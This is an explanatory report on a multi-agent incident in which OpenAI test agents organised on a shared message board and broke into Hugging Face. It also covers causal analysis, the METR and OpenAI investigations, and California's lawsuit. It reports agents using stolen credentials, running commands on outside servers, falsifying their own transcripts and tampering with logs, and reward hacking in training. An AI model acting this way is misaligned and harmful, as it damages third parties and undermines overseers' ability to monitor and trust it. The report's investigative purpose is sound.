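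OpenAI's report puts more weight on stealing solutions. The two accounts overlap, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both labels. Some agents may have been like Louis, the bomber who would have acted for either of two reasons. To find out, researchers would have to give agents full information about the scorer, the solutions, or both, and see whether they still attacked a copy of Hugging Face. Neither report describes such a test.

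METR's other findings also depend on inference to different degrees:

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | A text search of the transcripts, checked against random messages |
| About 700 joined the attack | Labels from an AI analyst |
| The order of events | Mostly estimated times, with a median error of 12 seconds in a test but a worst error of about nine hours |
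| One agent's discovery drew in the others | Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | AI labels of the agents' written reasoning |

### Whether any one agent made the difference

METR traced several turning points to particular agents. One agent founded the board that the attackers used, another found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and a third was the first to run its own commands on the company's servers.

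The attack would probably have happened without any one of these agents. A different agent had started another board about five hours before the main one, whose founder did not know about it. Agents in unrelated runs had found exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. According to OpenAI, an agent had confirmed the method for running commands before anyone used it.

These are cases of preemption, like that of the driver who swerved when the car was ready to make the same move. None of the three agents seems to be a but-for cause. Each can still be an actual cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, because we may hold fixed the fact that the potential substitutes did not act. This identifies which agent acted first, but removing that agent would have done little to protect Hugging Face.

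An agent that merely joined in matters even less to the outcome. If any one of the 700 could have carried out the attack alone, Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each a degree of responsibility of 1/700. This calculation is too simple, because the agents specialised and some made discoveries that hundreds of others used.

The agents were replaceable largely because most were copies of the same model. A single change to the research model would have altered about 95% of the attackers, so the model is a better candidate for a but-for cause than any of its copies. It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have attacked without the research model. Copies of Sol also ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and read private data, but at least one used a credential it had found on the board.

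The many copies also give a rough idea of what a rerun would show. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. The agents read one another's messages, so they were not independent trials, but a replacement for any one of them would very likely have joined too. Replaying one agent's decision with Shah's method would therefore show little effect. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out, but this didn't stop the others.

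Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that the AI analyst had ranked as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The coordinators may have been essential to the attack, but activity could also have fallen because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, or because the attack had produced little of use for tricking the scorer.

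### Without the message board

On 6 July, OpenAI erased an earlier message board while repairing damage that agents had done to its systems. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within a day.

Erasing the board was a post-policy intervention if we treat training as the stage at which a model's policy forms. The research model had trained during weeks when agents had a board, and OpenAI believes this training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. Closing those channels before training could have had a much larger effect than erasing the messages afterwards.

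METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some experiments, an agent ended its own run so that others could learn about the scorer, which would be pointless for an agent working alone. But in May an agent had used someone else's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a missing file. The most plausible guess is that fully isolated agents would still have misused some accounts but would not have penetrated Hugging Face so deeply.

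The agents' willingness to help one another also makes the group hard to model as a game. METR noticed no agents using others' findings without giving anything back, even though each had its own task and score. Some agents that took risks for the group thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose. One with a large remaining budget reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. An analyst who assumed that each agent's only payoff was its own score would probably have underestimated how much they would cooperate.

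### With different tasks or scoring

The evidence that unsolvable tasks contributed is stronger. OpenAI reports that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. Each of them was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as any other task. Differences between models are unlikely to explain this gap, since copies of the same models worked on both kinds of task.

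OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, so an agent that submitted the correct answer would have passed no matter how it got it. The agents studied the scorer mainly because they misunderstood the rules. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent in a causal game knows the true payoffs, so a game built on that assumption would not have included this motive.

Telling the agents how the scoring really worked might have prevented the attack, but only by letting them cheat successfully. Safer changes would be to remove the unsolvable tasks or to give credit to an agent that correctly reports that its task can't be solved. A developer could test both in a sealed copy of the evaluation.

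### What OpenAI tested afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that is the closest thing to a rerun. It measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall to less than 1% of its usual level when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This is good evidence that instructions affect the behavior, but OpenAI does not identify the model it tested or say that it recreated the shared board.

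Making each agent 100 times less likely to break out also doesn't necessarily make an incident 100 times less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 agents run independently and each has a 1% chance of breaking out and showing the others how. At least one is then almost certain to do so. If the instructions cut each agent's chance to 0.01%, the chance that at least one does so is still 63%.

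OpenAI also ran newer monitoring tools on old transcripts and found that one of them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, a security tool had flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

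The decision to resume these tests on 7 July passes the but-for test more easily than anything a single agent did. If the tests had not resumed, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running that week, and nothing else was set to launch them. This is relevant to California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Nobody has rerun the attack itself. METR could not query the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. A full rerun would also need a replica of Hugging Face and many repetitions with thousands of agents. A much smaller experiment would restore the model in a sealed environment, run it repeatedly with and without the messages that one agent had read, and count how often it joins the attack in each case.

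### False records and an unreliable analyst

If a transcript shows a harmless command where an agent really ran a harmful one, an investigator may blame the damage on whichever agent acted next.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that agents deliberately falsified. The falsifications METR found were all small, obvious tests, though it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

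Other records were incomplete or open to tampering. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over its host system to alter messages. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no successful attempt. Names on the board were also not fully reliable. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response.

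The AI analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced both false positives and false negatives. When it searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, it returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. When it searched for falsified records, it missed those of the agent that had founded the board. METR also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. This bias could do more harm than random mistakes because it could make the agents' motives look better throughout the report, and analyzing more transcripts would not correct it.

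METR also can't rule out that the analyst lied, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Human readers, or a model from another developer, could have checked its work by labelling the motives of a random sample of the 100 agents. The basic facts are more certain because separate records support them. Hugging Face's investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems, and credentials that OpenAI recovered matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

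### From the sequence of events to the root cause

Knowing which agent did what does not explain why the model was so ready to join an attack. In late July, METR called for investigations into that question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. Investigators, ideally led by independent researchers, would ask what motives led to the misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them.

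The questions agreed for METR's work at OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a hidden program but earned a reward by copying the original instead. Its review of one of the training runs behind the research model also found that agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often as training went on. This makes training a likely root cause, but it doesn't show which rewards were responsible. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the suspected rewards and run the same evaluation on it.

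Critics objected that the outside team was too small, that OpenAI had set the limits of the inquiry, and that a company able to redact a report should not get credit for an independent one. Some want investigators who can act without an invitation, as the US National Transportation Safety Board can. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that OpenAI's own report includes almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from its employees.

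### What the records should contain

Aircraft accident investigators often use a scheme by Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann that covers both the unsafe act and the conditions, supervision and organisation behind it. In July, the unsafe acts were the agents' break-ins, and the conditions included unsolvable tasks and a shared board. Supervision would cover the advice not to stop the June run. At the organisational level, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning more on internal coding work than on research like this.

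An incident report needs evidence about all of these. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes, but left much of the method open. The gaps in METR's evidence suggest what companies should record:

- **Identity.** Each running copy of a model needs an identifier that other agents can't use, linked to the model version, the task and the person who launched it. In July the agents chose their own names.
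- **Time.** Every action needs a reliable timestamp. METR's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate the rest.
- **Influence.** The log should show which messages an agent had read before it acted. Without this, an investigator can't distinguish an agent that copied an idea from one that had it independently.
- **Integrity.** The log should be stored where the agents can't change it.
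- **Means of rerunning.** The developer should keep the model, its instructions and its training records in a secure place where investigators can use them.
- **Human decisions.** The record should include who received each alert, what they knew and why they let the agents continue.

Identifiers are more useful when they also show which agents are copies of the same model. If an investigator treats 700 copies as 700 unrelated agents, each will seem to have made almost no difference.

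## What California must prove to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state has records of what hundreds of agents did, but its argument is about the company that launched them.

### The state's allegations

The defendants in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. The state sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conditions that harm or endanger many people at once, such as a polluted river.

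The state alleges that decisions OpenAI made before the attack helped cause it. It says OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to complete their tasks, and left out or removed safeguards when it trained and tested them. OpenAI then allegedly ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The state also says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. On this account, the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

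The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that the company did not do the continuous monitoring called for by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Smalley (*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

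OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The state disputes that OpenAI has cooperated, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

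The case has barely begun. The day after the filing, EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on the allegations. On 23 November, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported further remarks by Bonta but mentioned no court action.

### Cause in fact and cause in law

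Courts usually start with factual cause, which they establish with the but-for test. California judges ask juries whether something was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), counts something as a substantial factor if a reasonable person would think it helped bring about the harm. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but there can be other causes too.

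The instruction has an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Judges leave this sentence out when either of two independent causes would have been enough to cause the harm, like the lightning and the match in the forest fire.

Under another model instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor in causing harm can't avoid responsibility just because someone else's conduct was also a substantial factor. The instruction applies to negligence, which California does not plead here, but it shows that the usual civil rules don't depend much on finding a single culprit.

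These tests are much easier to apply to OpenAI than to its agents. Many of the agents could have replaced one another, but none would have been running that week if OpenAI had not resumed testing. California can therefore argue that the company caused the attack without identifying which agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Factual cause alone would make too many people liable. ExploitGym may also be a but-for cause of the attack, since it is the test OpenAI's agents were taking. So courts generally also require that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, though not the exact way it came about. OpenAI could say that it had no reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves on a message board. California could reply that OpenAI only had to foresee agents trained to find security flaws exploiting them on someone else's computers.

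### Whether an agent's choice breaks the chain

A later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility is called a superseding cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant who blames a third party's later misconduct must prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would find that conduct highly unusual or extraordinary, and that the defendant had no reason to expect it. The test for deliberate or criminal acts, in the Council's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen that someone would take advantage of the situation to commit such an act.

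Suppose a shop owner carelessly leaves the door unlocked and a burglar steals a customer's watch. The burglar chose to steal, but locks are meant to prevent burglary, so the burglar's choice probably doesn't excuse the owner. If a falling satellite had destroyed the watch instead, the owner would have a much better defence.

These rules do not fit an agent's choice well, because they refer to a third party and the law does not treat software as a person. The state goes further and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the agents' acts were the company's own. If a court agrees, there is no third party and the defence is unavailable.

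Even if a court treated the agents as third parties, OpenAI would struggle to prove that their conduct was extraordinary. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent and was testing whether it could break into software. In May, an agent had used someone else's credentials to search Hugging Face, and on 27 June a security tool had flagged the improvised message board. The pattern instruction that a California appeals court discussed in *Martinez v. Vintage Petroleum, Inc* (1998) also works against OpenAI, because a defendant stays liable if it should have realised that the third party might act as it did.

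Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing on the bill, found no case in which this defence had succeeded, though it did find an attempt. After its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that didn't exist, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

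Business groups feared that the bill would also stop defendants from using evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI may still argue that nobody could have predicted the attack, but not that the agents' independence alone excuses it. The statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the people of California, not Hugging Face, so it is uncertain whether a court will apply the statute to a suit of this kind.

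A structural causal model has no equivalent of a broken chain of causation. If OpenAI's decision and an agent's choice were both necessary for the harm, both are but-for causes, and the later one has no special status. Whether an intervening choice excuses whoever made it possible is a judgment about who should be held responsible for the harm.

### What each part of the case requires

To win penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the practice caused anyone to lose money or property. In a 2022 case about surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications, without requiring proof that any particular patient had relied on them. A private plaintiff does have to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. This rule applies to the four advocacy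 groups behind the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies.

A public nuisance claim requires California to prove more. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* requires proof that a condition affected a substantial number of people, that the seriousness of the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the defendant's conduct, and that the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Because the instruction is written for private plaintiffs, it also requires proof that the plaintiff suffered a special kind of harm, which a public authority need not show.

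| Part of the case | What California has to show | Causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for misleading statements | OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public | None to the attack |
| Returning money | OpenAI's practices cost someone money or brought in money | From the practices to the money |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct seriously endangered many people | From the conduct to the danger |
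| Court-ordered changes | The changes suit the problem | From each change to what agents do next |

OpenAI can challenge the nuisance claim by pointing out that the July attack hit only one company. California avoids this by describing a continuing danger to anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. It also cites other incidents. According to EconoTimes, the state alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May and June.

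A court can find a nuisance without tracing each harm to its source. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The public authorities did not have to prove which company's paint was on which wall. By analogy, California would not have to match each intrusion to an agent, though it would need evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger.

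The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack, they would owe $88 million. If it counted misleading statements, the total could be any amount, and California would need no evidence about the agents.

### The case for holding the company liable without tracing

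Strict liability goes further in this direction. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 460. Strict Liability for Ultrahazardous Activities* (2025), people who carry out ultrahazardous activities are responsible for the harm they cause others, however careful they were. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. Someone whose window breaks has to show that the blast broke it, but not that the blaster used too much dynamite.

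California does not plead strict liability against OpenAI, but Florida does in a suit over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida also pleads negligence and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat testing AI agents as an abnormally dangerous activity, like using dynamite, that carries strict liability. One objection to treating it that way is that most tests of agents harm no one.

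The best argument for strict liability is that it leaves the investigating to OpenAI, which has the agents' transcripts, the training records and the model, while a victim has access to none of them. If OpenAI must pay for the harm whether or not it was careless, it has a reason to find out what went wrong so that it can avoid paying again. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability can also make a company consider how much of a dangerous activity to carry out, whereas under a negligence rule a company that takes due care is not liable however much it does. Under strict liability, a developer might therefore run fewer agents at once, which a court looking only for careless mistakes might never think to require.

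A duty-of-care claim also needs little tracing. A court could compare OpenAI's monitoring with what a reasonable developer would have done, and ask whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's finding that its newer monitoring would have raised an alert before the breach makes the second question easier, though the court would still have to decide whether staff would have acted on the alert.

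The opposing view is that holding developers accountable without a causal explanation means punishing whoever is easiest to find. If careful and careless developers face the same penalty, neither learns what to change. Such a penalty also treats a harm that the developer could easily have prevented the same as one that nobody could have prevented. California itself seems to want an explanation. In its complaint, it criticises OpenAI for withholding details about the full range of incidents and insists on the need to understand "what went wrong". The state thinks it has enough information to sue but not to judge how much danger remains.

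### When a named person takes the blame

The argument for tracing is strongest when the rule names a person instead of a company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it by putting the blame on the nearest human operator.

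In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. By then, federal investigators had found that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had criticised the company's safety culture. The driver's inattention was a cause, but without the investigation it might have looked like the whole explanation.

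At OpenAI, the obvious candidates for the same role are the staff on call on 27 June. They advised that there was no need to stop the test run, and a rule that every run must have a named owner could have made one of them answer for the attack. Whether that would be fair depends on what they could see, whether they had the authority to stop the run, and what would have happened if they had stopped it. These are causal questions about people, and no one can answer them from the agents' message logs.

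But naming an owner is dangerous only if it is the wrong one. A company can change the training, pay for monitoring and stop every test at once, while an employee on a night shift often can't. California has so far named only organisations. Elish's warning will apply more strongly if the state later replaces some of the placeholders with individuals.

### Europe's presumptions

The EU's position falls between these. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, but the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

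The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
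- If proof is still excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it may have to explain how its AI system works inside. The claimant doesn't have to. The directive keeps causation as a condition of liability, but where a presumption applies, uncertainty about causation counts against the manufacturer. This also gives companies a reason to keep good logs, since a presumption is hard to rebut without them.

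Hugging Face could not have used these rules against OpenAI, even in Europe. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. OpenAI had also never put the research model on the market.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have covered more of these issues. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to deal with claims based on fault. In some cases, it would have let a court presume that a defendant's breach of a duty of care had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law still governs claims based on fault.

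### Where a court would still need to trace causes

California doesn't need to say much about individual agents because they all belonged to one company. Suppose instead that the copies of the research model had belonged to one developer and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to another. At least one copy of Sol used a credential it found on the shared board, so Sol's developer could argue that its agents would have done no harm without the other company's discoveries. To test this argument, a court would need a record of which agent had read which message, and might also need to rerun the agents.

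Joint and several liability would let Hugging Face recover its economic losses from either company before anyone had divided responsibility between them. But the company that paid would want the other to contribute. For example, the first company's agents alone might have caused $2 million of damage, the second's alone none, and both together $10 million. The first company adds $2 million if we count it first and $10 million if we count it second, so its Shapley share is the average, $6 million. The second adds nothing if we count it first and $8 million if we count it second, so its share is $4 million. The arithmetic is easy, but even under strict liability, someone has to establish how much damage each company's agents would have caused without the other's.

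A judge also needs causal knowledge to choose a remedy, even in a case against a single company. Orders to cut off internet access, remove unsolvable tasks or change the rewards in training would each act on a different cause of the attack. A judge who doesn't know which causes mattered may order the wrong change and leave the danger in place, or order all three and burden the company heavily for little benefit.

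Companies will also adapt to the court's decision. If the court penalizes OpenAI for every loss of control the company records, OpenAI will have a reason to look for fewer of them or to define the term more narrowly. Reported incidents could then fall even if the agents' behavior did not change. An order that fixed the definition in advance and gave an outside monitor access to the logs would make this harder.
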